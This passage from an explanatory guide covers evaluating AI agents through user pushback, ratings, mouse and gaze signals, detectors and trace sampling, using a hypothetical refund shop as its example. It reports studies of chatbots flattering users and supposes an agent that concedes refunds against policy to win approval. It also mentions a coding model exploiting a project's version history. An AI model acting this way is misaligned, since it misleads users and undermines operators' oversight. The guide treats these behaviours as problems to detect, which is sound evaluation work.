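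In voice calls, the transcript also loses the tone of voice. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) examined real calls between patients and a clinical voice agent. In one call, a patient answered "No." twice, eighteen turns apart, and human annotators heard frustration in only one of the two. Across six calls, models given only the text detected the first frustrated turn in two, and in both the patient had put the complaint into words. Models given the audio detected it in three or four. Six calls are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they give a good reason not to describe a call as calm from its transcript alone.

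### SWE-chat: pushback and surviving code

Programmers leave a fuller record than most users because their tools log which of the agent's lines they kept. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects sessions from developers who installed Entire, an open-source program that logs their work with coding agents. Entire stores each log in a separate branch of the project's code repository, links it to the commits (saved changes to the code), and records whether a person or the agent wrote each line. The researchers' software searches GitHub for public repositories with such logs, downloads them, and removes personal details and passwords. By September 2026 it had gathered almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls.

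These developers chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Early adopters working in public may well behave differently from programmers at a bank, for example.

Baumann and colleagues sort pushback into three categories. In a correction, the user supplies a fix or a new direction ("you changed the wrong file"). In a rejection, the user refuses the work without saying what would be better ("undo that"). In a failure report, the user says something doesn't work ("the tests are failing"). They count interruptions separately, since the log records these directly. They measure by turn, which is one prompt and the agent's response, and corresponds to a work segment. In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted in 4.5%, or 50.2% together.

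The figure of half of all turns uses a wide definition of a correction, so it includes more than the agent's mistakes. For example, it counts a user changing the requirements halfway through, as in "on second thought, skip the tests". *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) counts a change of approach only if something the agent did caused it, so rates under the two definitions are not comparable.

A language model labelled each prompt after reading the session up to that point. On 100 prompts that two people had also labelled, the model was right 79% of the time about whether there was pushback and 67% of the time about which kind. The two people agreed with each other 94% and 89% of the time on the same questions. If the model's 21% error rate holds across the dataset, the true pushback rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds of turns, depending on the mix of false alarms and misses. If these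 roughly cancelled out, the true rate would be close to the measured 45.7%.

Users also push back in sessions that go well. Another model scored each session from 0 to 100 for how well it had gone, and 87.5% of sessions got 50 or more. Much of the pushback must therefore have come in sessions that ended reasonably well, as part of getting the work right. Users also interrupt disproportionately often when the agent leaves its planning mode. This step was the agent's last recorded action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, but it makes up only 0.1% of all its actions. The users had read the plan and wanted something changed before the agent touched the code.

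Users push back only on failures they notice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used pushback to identify failures in 20,574 coding sessions and found that 91.49% of the visible resolutions required an explicit correction by the user. That figure is partly a product of the method, which doesn't count mistakes that the agent fixes before the user objects.

For the code itself, Baumann and colleagues use two measures:

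coding efficiency = agent lines that survive into the commit / all lines the agent produced

survival rate = agent lines that survive into the commit / agent lines left when the agent had finished

Efficiency counts lines that the agent wrote and later replaced itself, while survival rate excludes them. Suppose an agent writes 120 lines, overwrites 20 of them, and the user commits 60 of the remaining 100. Its efficiency is 50% and its survival rate is 60%. In SWE-chat, efficiency was 59.4% and survival rate was 65.4%. People deleted most of the lost code before committing.

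Deleted code need not have been useless, since a developer might rewrite an idea in another file. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, and in 92 cases nothing like the deleted code appeared in the commit. The commit is only one moment, however. Cursor's "Keep Rate", as Heule and Katz describe it, measures how much of the agent's code is still in the user's project after fixed intervals, so it also registers a repair made a week later. (Kept edits can serve as a reward in training too.)

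Neither measure shows whether anyone read the code. Efficiency was 65.0% in vibe-coding sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, compared with 55.9% where people and the agent wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher figure may reflect better-targeted work or less scrutiny. Their security scan somewhat supports the second explanation. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, about three times the rate in jointly written commits. Differences between projects could account for part of that gap, but a team that rewarded its agent for code that survives would risk rewarding insecure code.

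A rise in efficiency over time also doesn't prove that agents improved. Efficiency rose from 44.3% to 59.4% between the April and September 2026 releases of the dataset, but the mixture of people and tools changed too. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

The dataset also lacks some of the worst sessions. If a developer throws away everything the agent did, there is no commit, and the log never reaches the public repository. The researchers calculated how this could affect the average success score of 73.2. If a share *a* of all sessions were missing for this reason and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 73.2 × (1 − *a*).

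| Missing sessions, as a share of all | Average success score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

Nobody knows which row is right. The hypothetical refund shop has an advantage here because it stores every trace, whether or not the customer liked the result.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Some users read an answer and do nothing that a log of messages and edits would record. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, asked whether the way people read can serve as feedback instead. Crowd workers each picked a topic, asked language models at least three questions about it, and judged the answers. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where on the page the worker was looking. The researchers dropped 24 of the 83 workers, mostly for poor tracking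 or careless work, which left 59 workers and 1,336 tasks.

In 695 comparisons, a worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better. A model given only the question and the answers predicted the choice correctly 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A predictor that used mouse and gaze measurements, such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far down they got, was right 64% of the time. Its accuracy was 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data.

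The gain is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the comparisons, including those they then tested on, which tends to inflate accuracy. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. Even at 64%, the predictor is wrong about more than one comparison in three, so it may help to rank thousands of answers but is weak evidence of whether a particular user was pleased.

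The length of the answer determined which signal was useful. People read short answers without touching the mouse, so its position was only weakly related to where they were looking, and the predictor relied more on gaze. Long answers didn't fit in their box, so people had to move the mouse there to scroll, and the pointer then followed their eyes closely. The researchers trained eight small models on the predictions and had another language model score the answers on a ten-point scale. Predictions based on mouse data without gaze raised the score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone. Adding gaze cut the improvement to 0.19, perhaps because webcam estimates are noisy.

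Reading time can be misleading. Joachims and colleagues cite one study in which it indicated interest in news stories and another in which it varied too much between people and tasks to indicate whether a search result was relevant. A customer seeking a refund who spends a minute on one paragraph may be pleased with it or unable to understand it.

This modest gain comes with a considerable loss of privacy. People can choose whether to click a thumbs-down, but they can't read without moving their eyes, and few would expect a shop to store the path of their mouse. The workers in the study had consented, an ethics board had approved it, and the researchers kept no video. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent. Websites need permission through the browser to use a camera, but not to record mouse movements, so the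 only safeguard there is the company's own decision to ask. If it does ask, it faces selection bias, as with ratings, because only some users will agree.

### A dissatisfaction detector in numbers

A team can combine several signals into a detector that flags sessions in which the user was probably dissatisfied. Suppose the refund shop builds one, and 4,000 of its 20,000 weekly sessions leave the user dissatisfied. The detector catches 3,200 of these (80%) and wrongly flags 1,600 of the other 16,000 (10%), so 67% of its 4,800 flags are right.

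The formula is the one for ratings from unequal response rates, with the detector's hit rate s and false-alarm rate f in place of the two groups' response rates:

precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is again the share of dissatisfied users. If the shop improves its agent and p falls, the detector's flags become less reliable, even though the detector has not changed.

| Dissatisfied users | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
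|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,200 | 1,600 | 67% |
| 10% | 1,600 | 1,800 | 47% |
| 5% | 800 | 1,900 | 30% |
| 1% | 160 | 1,980 | 7% |

In the last row, someone would have to read about thirteen flagged sessions to find one unhappy customer. The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row because they come from satisfied users, who are the large majority in every row. To keep 67% precision when only 5% of users are dissatisfied, the shop would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 2%.

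Real detectors may be much worse than the invented one in the shop example. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The task was to tell from a user's next message whether the answer before it was one of these, as it was for 17.8% of the 824 messages. Each method's score was its average precision as it went from flagging only the surest cases to flagging everything. Random guessing would score 17.8%, and the best methods scored about 33%. A detector as good as the shop's would have scored at least 50%, if its surest flags were also its most accurate. However, the dataset is small, and a whole session offers more evidence than one message.

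Some of the errors are easy to understand. After an answer about programming a search function, one user sent only a line of code, and the models mistook the change of subject for displeasure. Another user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and replied to the draft with "SHORTER". That reply was easier to recognise as a complaint when read with the user's previous message. Adding the previous message improved the score for several methods, but not all.

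The shop can also use its detector to estimate the share of dissatisfied users across all sessions, including those without ratings, even if it can't trust each flag. The detector flags 24% of sessions. Subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate gives (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%, which is the true share.

It does require knowing both rates, and the shop can learn them only from users' own verdicts, for example by calling a random sample of users and comparing their answers with the flags. Suppose the shop believes the false-alarm rate is 10% when it is actually 12%. If 20% of users are dissatisfied, the shop will estimate 22%, which is tolerable. If only 1% are dissatisfied, it will estimate nearly 4%.

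## When users approve of bad work

Even if every customer of the refund shop left an honest rating, the headphones customer would still give a thumbs-up to a refund on the wrong order. An honest rating records how the work looked to the user at the time. It can be too favourable because the agent agreed with the user, the answer looked thorough, the user couldn't check it, or the damage came later or affected someone else.

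### Agreement

In an early test, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed comparisons in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. It described each pair by 23 features, including whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a regression to see which features predicted the choice. With the other features held equal, people tended to prefer the answer that matched their beliefs. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a large language model trained on the same data. But the matching answers may have been better in some way the 23 features missed.

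An experiment can rule that out, because the researchers decide which users the chatbot agrees with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as having excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

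| Outcome in the live conversations (scales of 1 to 7) | Agreeing version compared with disapproving version |
|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | 0.46 points higher (9%) |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | 0.61 points higher (13%) |
| Belief in having been right | 1.03 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The experiment had no neutral version, so the gap in quality ratings is between replies that told participants they were right and replies that told them they were wrong. A tactful reply that found fault on both sides might have scored closer to the flattering one. Nobody knew who had really been right, so the disapproving reply must also have been unfair at times and deserved its lower ratings. The other two experiments largely address this second problem. Their participants imagined themselves in disputes from an online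 forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and they still rated the flattering reply higher in quality, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other.

Users don't seem to recognise the flattery. Participants often called the chatbot "objective" or "fair", and did so about equally often whether or not it flattered them. Asking users whether an agent is impartial would therefore not reveal the problem. Suspicion of AI didn't protect people either. Cheng and colleagues gave participants the same reply, telling some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Those told it came from an AI rated it lower but were swayed just as much.

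It is less certain how often everyday ratings reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was the right response. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that preference data was not consistently more sycophantic than the example answers that developers also use in training. That result bears more on where models pick up the habit than on what users reward. Together these findings suggest that the danger is concentrated in cases where the user is wrong and wants to hear otherwise. Customers who dispute a refusal are often in that position. If one insists that the shop allows returns for 60 days, an agent that gives way will probably get a better rating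 than one that quotes the 30-day rule. (OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users, a case that the discussion of training takes up.)

### Length, layout and tone

People who vote between two answers also respond to how the answers look. The best-known source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and pick the better reply. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a strength and assumes that the difference between two strengths determines how often one beats the other. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, added style to the calculation. With length as the only style feature, the formula is

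log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + c·x

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, x measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and c is how strongly length sways voters. Arena describes this as giving the difference in length its own score, as each model has. The regression finds the values of a, b and c that best fit all the votes. Comparing a with b shows which model voters would prefer if both answers were equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) made the same estimate for an automatic grader, which also favoured longer answers.

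The method can separate length from content only because each model writes the longer answer in some comparisons and the shorter one in others. Suppose the shop asks customers to choose between replies from two versions of its agent, and the new version wins 596 of 1,000 votes.

| | Votes | New version wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version's reply is longer | 900 | 558 | 62% |
| New version's reply is shorter | 100 | 38 | 38% |
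| All votes | 1,000 | 596 | 60% |

The version that writes the longer reply wins 62% of the time. The regression estimates equal strength for both versions and attributes the whole lead to length, with c at about 0.49 if x is 1 for the longer reply and −1 for the shorter. If the new version had written the longer reply every time, no one could tell from the votes whether it won because it was better or because it wrote more.

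Length affects real votes much more than layout does. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives a coefficient of 0.2381 for length, 0.0290 for headers, 0.0201 for lists and 0.0135 for bold type. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit increase on the regression's length scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while a one-unit increase in headers adds less than a percentage point. Answers with a positive tone gained a little, neutral and negative ones lost a little, and emoji made almost no difference.

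Confidence is harder to measure than the number of bullet points, and cheerfulness is only a rough proxy for it. The flattery experiments hint that confidence matters, since participants who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more by its agreement. Speed can matter too. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another ranking based on users' votes, which corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting. A team comparing two agents should therefore record how long each one took.

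Correcting for length can subtract part of a real improvement if voters preferred the longer messages for their content. For example, the refund agent told the headphones customer only that the refund had gone through. If the message had added "order 5180, phone case, $24", the customer would have seen the mistake at once. Comparing the raw and corrected rankings shows how much of a lead depends on length, but somebody has to read the answers to find out whether the extra words were useful.

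### Work the user can't check

Users often have good reasons not to check. Suppose one refund in a hundred goes to the wrong order and costs the customer $36, the difference between the headphones and the phone case. The expected loss is 36 cents, which few people would spend five minutes to avoid. A customer who notices that a refund is $3 short may let it go because fixing it would take another 20 minutes. Both customers may honestly say they are satisfied.

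Even experts can misjudge work they know well. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers on average overestimated its benefit by 40 percentage points (METR, 2026), believing it had saved them about a fifth of their time.

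The slowdown itself is out of date, and METR has had trouble replacing it with a reliable new figure.

| Period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 developers, measured time with and without AI | 19% longer with AI (range 2% to 39% longer) |
| Late 2025 | 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
| Late 2025 | 47 new developers | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |
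| Early 2026 | 349 technical workers' own estimates | Median of 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value |
| November 2026 | People using a newer or an older Claude model on one fixed task | 1.8 times as fast with the newer model |

By the late-2025 trial, developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the results less reliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that 30% to 50% of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The trial therefore lacked many of the tasks where AI helps most, and some of the keenest AI users refused to take part. The researchers believe that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but regard their data as very weak evidence of how much.

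The survey estimates are much higher, and METR gives reasons to distrust them. People who quickly build an interactive dashboard with AI may count all the time it would have taken by hand as time saved, even though they would never have built it that way. METR therefore asked about the value of people's work as well as its speed. Seven respondents reported a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, though they may have overcorrected.

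The November result comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot in which everyone had the same eight-hour task of making a program run faster. Participants using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Assigning the same task to everyone prevents people from choosing which work to submit. But everyone in the pilot used AI, so it doesn't measure the speedup over working without AI.

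The evidence for a gap between perceived and measured speed therefore still comes mainly from the 2025 trial. METR wrote in May 2026 that it knew of no other study that had collected both figures from the same people on the same measure. The size of the gap may well have changed as the tools changed. Developers' impressions still had some value. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the later data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Developers may be better at judging which tasks suit an agent than how much time it saves.

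Users' impressions of AI tools can also worsen while the tools improve. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Models improved greatly over that year. Developers may have become more realistic, or may now compare this month's agent with last month's instead of with working by hand. A team that tracked only reported savings might conclude that its agent had become much worse.

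### Costs that come later or fall on others

Users sometimes discover mistakes only after they have given a rating. *RLHS* (2025) compared an assistant trained on immediate feedback with one trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account. People were more satisfied with the first assistant right after the conversation, but they rated the second more highly in hindsight, and it served their interests better by the study's own measure of utility. The later judgement was more accurate because people had information they lacked right after the conversation.

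Asking for ratings later doesn't help if the harm falls on someone who never rates the agent. In the flattery experiments, that person was the other party to the conflict. When Cheng and colleagues had participants write to that person, 75% of those who had received the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one. A rating a month later might still be high, because users who believe they were right have no reason to lower it.

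When someone approves an agent's bad work on the job, the extra work often falls to a colleague. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task records and calendar entries. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the study could compare how work changed at firms that had just adopted them with how it changed at firms that had not. Coding agents made people more productive at writing code, but not all of that gain reached finished software. Colleagues took longer to check each code change, commented more and sent a larger share back for revision.

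The developer who uses the agent gets a faster first draft and gives the rating, while the colleague who checks the draft does the extra work and is never asked for a rating. Atlassian's survey fits this pattern, since engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. Security flaws in accepted code, such as those found in SWE-chat, can also harm the people who use the software. A team could ask the colleague for a rating as well, or record how many rounds of revision each of the agent's changes needed.

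When the refund agent breaks the 30-day limit, the shop itself pays, and the customer will be no less pleased a week later.

### Where the user's verdict is the standard

Users' opinions can still be a good substitute for a reviewer's, because users know what they wanted and are the best judges of their own tastes and needs. If a customer wants to exchange headphones they bought as a birthday present and the agent promptly refunds them instead, a reviewer who sees a valid refund in the trace may call the session a success, but the customer is right to call it a failure.

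Users may also value something other than what the team measures. One developer whom METR invited back in late 2025 hesitated to work without AI for part of the time, saying, "I really like using AI!" Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Making work less tiring is a benefit even if the work takes just as long. Users who like AI for this reason are mistaken only if they also say it saves them time when it doesn't. A team that wants to know about speed should measure it separately.

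Complaints about correct refusals can also suggest that a policy needs changing. If dozens of customers a week are angry that the agent refused them because a fault appeared on day 31, the shop's managers can use those complaints to reconsider the 30-day limit. The agent should not respond to them by making its own exceptions.

### Checking approval against outcomes

The shop can start by checking how often the agent makes mistakes in sessions that customers rated thumbs-up. It picks 200 of these sessions at random from one month, and a reviewer compares each customer's request with the order refunded, the amount and the policy. At five minutes per session, this takes about 17 hours. If the reviewer finds 10 mistakes, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a range of about 3% to 9%. The shop can also mix in some thumbs-down sessions and hide all the ratings, so that the reviewer doesn't assume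 the customer was right to approve.

When the shop follows up a week later, it should ask the same customers. Comparing each person's two answers shows who changed their mind, whereas comparing weekly averages would mix changes of mind with changes in who replied. If 200 customers who approved on the day answer again and 12 are now unhappy, the shop should review those 12 sessions closely. Some will involve wrong refunds, and in others the bank was slow and the customer blamed the agent. Customers who received too much money will not be among the 12, so the follow-up can't replace a reviewer's check.

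The reviewer should separately label cases where the right answer was unwelcome, such as a correctly refused refund. Without that label, these sessions look the same in the ratings as sessions where the agent failed.

Suppose the shop now randomly samples 1,000 sessions, follows up to get a verdict from every customer, and has reviewers judge whether the agent did the right thing. The results are invented and based on the earlier assumption that 20% of customers are dissatisfied.

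| | Agent was correct | Agent was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer approved | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Customer disapproved | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Customers approved of 80% of the 1,000 sessions, and the agent's work was correct in 85%, but approval and correctness differed in 130 sessions. In 40 of these, customers approved of a mistake, including 8 refunds to the wrong order. These 40 sessions account for more than a quarter of the agent's mistakes. In the other 90, customers disapproved of correct work. Of those, 60 were proper refusals and the rest were mostly slow replies. At the same rates, 20,000 sessions a week would include 800 approved mistakes and 1,800 cases where customers disapproved of correct work.

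Suppose a new version of the agent gives in whenever a customer objects to a refusal. The 60 refused customers get their money and approve. Approval rises from 80% to 86%, while correctness falls from 85% to 79%. If the shop averaged the two into one score, that score would stay at 82.5% and the change would not show.

Keeping approval and correctness separate also lets the shop use ratings to improve how the agent refuses. Suppose another 40 customers in the sample were correctly refused but still approved of the session, so that 40 of the 100 refused customers were satisfied. If the agent explained the rule more clearly and offered a repair, and 50 of the 100 were then satisfied, approval would rise only one point, to 81%, and correctness would stay at 85%.

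## Choosing which sessions people review

The refund shop's reviewers can read about 200 of its 20,000 weekly sessions. Starting with the sessions customers complained about helps them find faults quickly, but it is a poor way to estimate how often the agent goes wrong. In the earlier invented sample of 1,000 sessions, customers disapproved of 200. A manager who read only those 200 would put the error rate at 55%, when it was 15% across the whole sample, and would miss all 40 mistakes that customers had approved.

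Complaints also come disproportionately from people who can check the work. Potts and Sudhof compared subject areas and found that visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where many users can spot a mistake. In creative writing, the assistant disproportionately often misunderstood what the user wanted but gave an answer plausible enough that nobody pointed out the mistake. The makers of a general assistant who read only complaints would therefore learn much more about its failures in coding than in creative writing.

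### Ways to choose

A team may read sessions to discover how the agent fails or to estimate how often it fails. Any selection method that finds new failures works for discovery, but an estimate requires every session to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

| Way of choosing | Example from the refund shop | For discovering failures | For estimating how common they are |
|---|---|---|---|
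| Simple random | Any 200 of the week's sessions | Slow, and likely to miss rare kinds | Yes |
| Stratified (random within each task or user group) | 100 about refunds, 100 about deliveries | Good for small groups | Yes, after weighting |
| Triggered by feedback or errors | Thumbs-down, or a failed tool call | Good for faults that users or software notice | No |
| Disagreement between signals | A thumbs-up in a session the detector flagged | Good for faults that one signal misses | No |
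| Search for unusual sessions | An odd sequence of tool calls | Good for faults nobody has thought of | No |

hamel.dev advises teams to explore widely at first and rely more on signals as they learn which ones matter. It also recommends keeping some random traces in every batch, so that reviewers can still come across failures that the current signals don't describe.

In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) measured how much targeting helps. From a public pool of runs with simulated airline and shop customers, they drew 100 at random, 100 with at least ten user messages, and 100 that simple rules had picked out for signs such as rephrased requests, thanks, or failed and repeated tool calls. Three experts judged whether each run gave a developer at least one plausible idea for improving the agent, without knowing how the run had been selected. By majority vote, 54 of the random runs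 did, compared with 74 of the long ones and 82 of those the rules had picked out.

The gap between 74 and 82 could easily be chance, and the experts agreed only moderately about what was informative. The advantage over random selection is better supported, and it didn't come only from picking more failures. Among runs that passed the benchmark's check, 67% of those with signals were informative, compared with 41% of the random ones. But 70% of the long runs failed the check, compared with 37% of the random runs, so treating the long runs as typical would have nearly doubled the estimated failure rate.

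Rules like these would classify the headphones refund as a good session, because its only signal is the customer's thanks. The error is easier to catch by comparing the $24 refund with the $60 price of the item the customer named, since the two should match. A program that looks for such mismatches would put the session near the front of the queue, along with some legitimate partial refunds.

*EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that uses two agents to extract clinical trial results into a table. Its review queue, which relies on disagreement, held 15.6% of the cells and 40% of the errors. Reviewing those cells raised the table's accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number at random would have raised it to only 93.0%. Many of the remaining errors were in cells that both agents had left empty, so there was no disagreement to flag them.

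To find unusual behaviour, *Hodoscope* (2026) places agents' actions on a two-dimensional map and looks for regions where one group, such as the runs of one model, has more than its share. It then ranks the group's actions by

score = weight for over-representation × distance to the nearest action already selected

The weight favours behaviour specific to the group, and the distance keeps reviewers from getting many examples of the same behaviour. In one test, the map highlighted a cluster of actions in which a coding model exploited a project's version history. The refund shop could use the same method to compare sessions from before and after an update. Unusual sessions aren't necessarily bad, though, since some will simply involve an unusual customer.

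A method for choosing cases can be good at both finding failures and estimating how often they occur. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing test cases for models that classify code, for example by whether it contains a security flaw. Selecting cases by the model's uncertainty worked well for finding failures early, and using features from the model's internal representations gave more robust estimates of accuracy. Methods from survey statistics did not systematically trade one aim for the other. A team reviewing an agent can also use one sample for both aims, though the ranking of methods may not carry over, because agents don't give a single label with a confidence score.

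### The weighted failure rate

The shop's detector, which combines signs of dissatisfaction in what customers do and write, has flagged 4,800 of the week's 20,000 sessions. Suppose reviewers read 100 flagged sessions and 100 unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group. They count anything the shop would want to fix as a failure, including slow or confusing replies, so the failure rate across all sessions should be somewhat higher than the 15% in which the agent did the wrong thing. They find 60 failures among the flagged sessions and 6 among the unflagged.

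The tempting calculation is 66 failures in 200 sessions, or 33%. It is wrong because flagged sessions make up half of the sample but only 24% of the week's sessions. Each flagged session in the sample represents 48 sessions, and each unflagged one represents 152. The estimated number of failures is therefore 60 × 48 + 6 × 152, or 3,792. As a rate, this is

(4,800 × 0.60 + 15,200 × 0.06) / 20,000 = 19%

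The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another, is

√(0.24² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.76² × 0.06 × 0.94 / 100) = 2.2 percentage points

So the true rate is probably between 15% and 23%. If the shop drew 200 sessions at random from the whole week, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and the shop would need about 330 sessions to match the precision of the split sample. A random 200 would also contain only about 38 failures, compared with 66 in the split sample.

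If the reviewers read only flagged sessions, they would miss about 912 of the 3,792 failures, or nearly a quarter. The 912 is a rough estimate based on six sessions, and the true number could be anywhere from about 340 to 1,900. Compared with an even split, reading 80 flagged and 120 unflagged sessions would reduce the standard error slightly, to 2.1 points, but would find about 11 fewer failures, so the even split is reasonable.

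Splitting human review unevenly across groups of sessions can save more work when an automatic grader also scores the sessions. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found that the savings are greatest when, among other conditions, the grader predicts human ratings well in some groups and badly in others. People can then review fewer sessions from the groups where the grader is reliable.

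The weighting works only if reviewers choose sessions at random within each group and the team knows how large each group is. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a test of coding and office agents that deliberately over-samples imperfect runs, therefore stores each annotated run's group and its probability of selection. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark made from long-running conversations, added 364 messages that depended on memory of earlier conversation because its main sample, which mirrors the traffic, contained only 40. It uses the added messages for comparisons but never to calculate how common something is. A team that adds sessions by hand because they look interesting should also leave them out of such calculations, since their chance of selection is unknown.

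### Annotation queues

An annotation queue is a list of traces awaiting review, with a form for the reviewer's judgement. According to Datadog's *Annotation Queues*, a team can add traces by hand or write a rule that sends in up to 5% of the new traces that match a filter, such as a failed automatic check or a slow reply. The queue's owner can assign traces to particular reviewers. For its split sample, the refund shop would write one rule to send in about 2% of flagged sessions and another to send in about 0.7% of unflagged ones.

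The rules apply only to traces that arrive after they are written, so a team that writes one after an incident has to add the affected sessions by hand. A queue holds at most 1,000 records, and the rule pauses when the queue is full. At 200 sessions a week, the shop would reach the limit in five weeks. Unless it then started a new queue, sessions from the sixth week on could not be selected, and the estimate would not cover them.

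The order of the queue matters too. *Signal-Based Triage Queue*, part of the manual for the annotation tool Potato, explains how to put the most suspect traces first, based on agent errors, thumbs-down ratings or low automatic scores. A banner can show reviewers why a trace has priority. This helps a team find faults quickly, but if reviewers run out of time halfway through, they will have read only the most suspect half of the queue, even if the team filled it at random. To estimate how common faults are, the shop should shuffle the queue and turn off the banner, just as it hides ratings from reviewers.

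Reviewers can easily slip from finding failures to estimating how common they are without noticing. Langfuse's *Error Analysis for LLM Applications* selects 100 of 505 traces from a chatbot that helps a parent with phone problems, aiming for "coverage, not randomness", which is sensible for finding failures. Conversations in which the user wrote more than once make up 11% of the sample but 2% of the chatbot's sessions. The guide then calculates "failure rates" from this sample and uses them to decide what to repair first.

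The highest rate, 58%, is for the chatbot posing as the parent's real child. It comes from 19 labelled traces, and Langfuse calls the results illustrative until all 100 are labelled. With 19 random traces, the true rate could be from 34% to 80%. Labelling the other 81 would narrow that range, but the sample would still over-represent some kinds of session.

### How many traces to read

For a random sample, the usual formula is

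n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected failure rate, e is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. A team with no idea of the rate uses p = 0.5, which gives the largest sample. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a study of flaws in software that calls language models, used this formula to get 384 for a margin of 5 percentage points. If the refund shop expects a rate of 19%, it needs about 237 sessions. Halving the margin quadruples the number. The size of the total hardly matters: for 20,000 sessions, the 384 falls only to 377.

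A margin of 5 points is too wide for measuring rare failures. If 160 of the week's 20,000 refund and other sessions (0.8%) involve the wrong order, a random sample of 100 traces has a 45% chance of including none of them (0.992^100). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a first review of roughly 100 traces can't give a stable rate for rare failures, and that estimating that rate requires a separate sampling design.

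A team that reviews n random sessions and finds no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three.

| Random sessions read, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a week at the refund shop |
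|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

Rare failures are easier to find if a team searches all sessions for a telltale sign, such as a refund that doesn't match the item's price, and reads the matching sessions.

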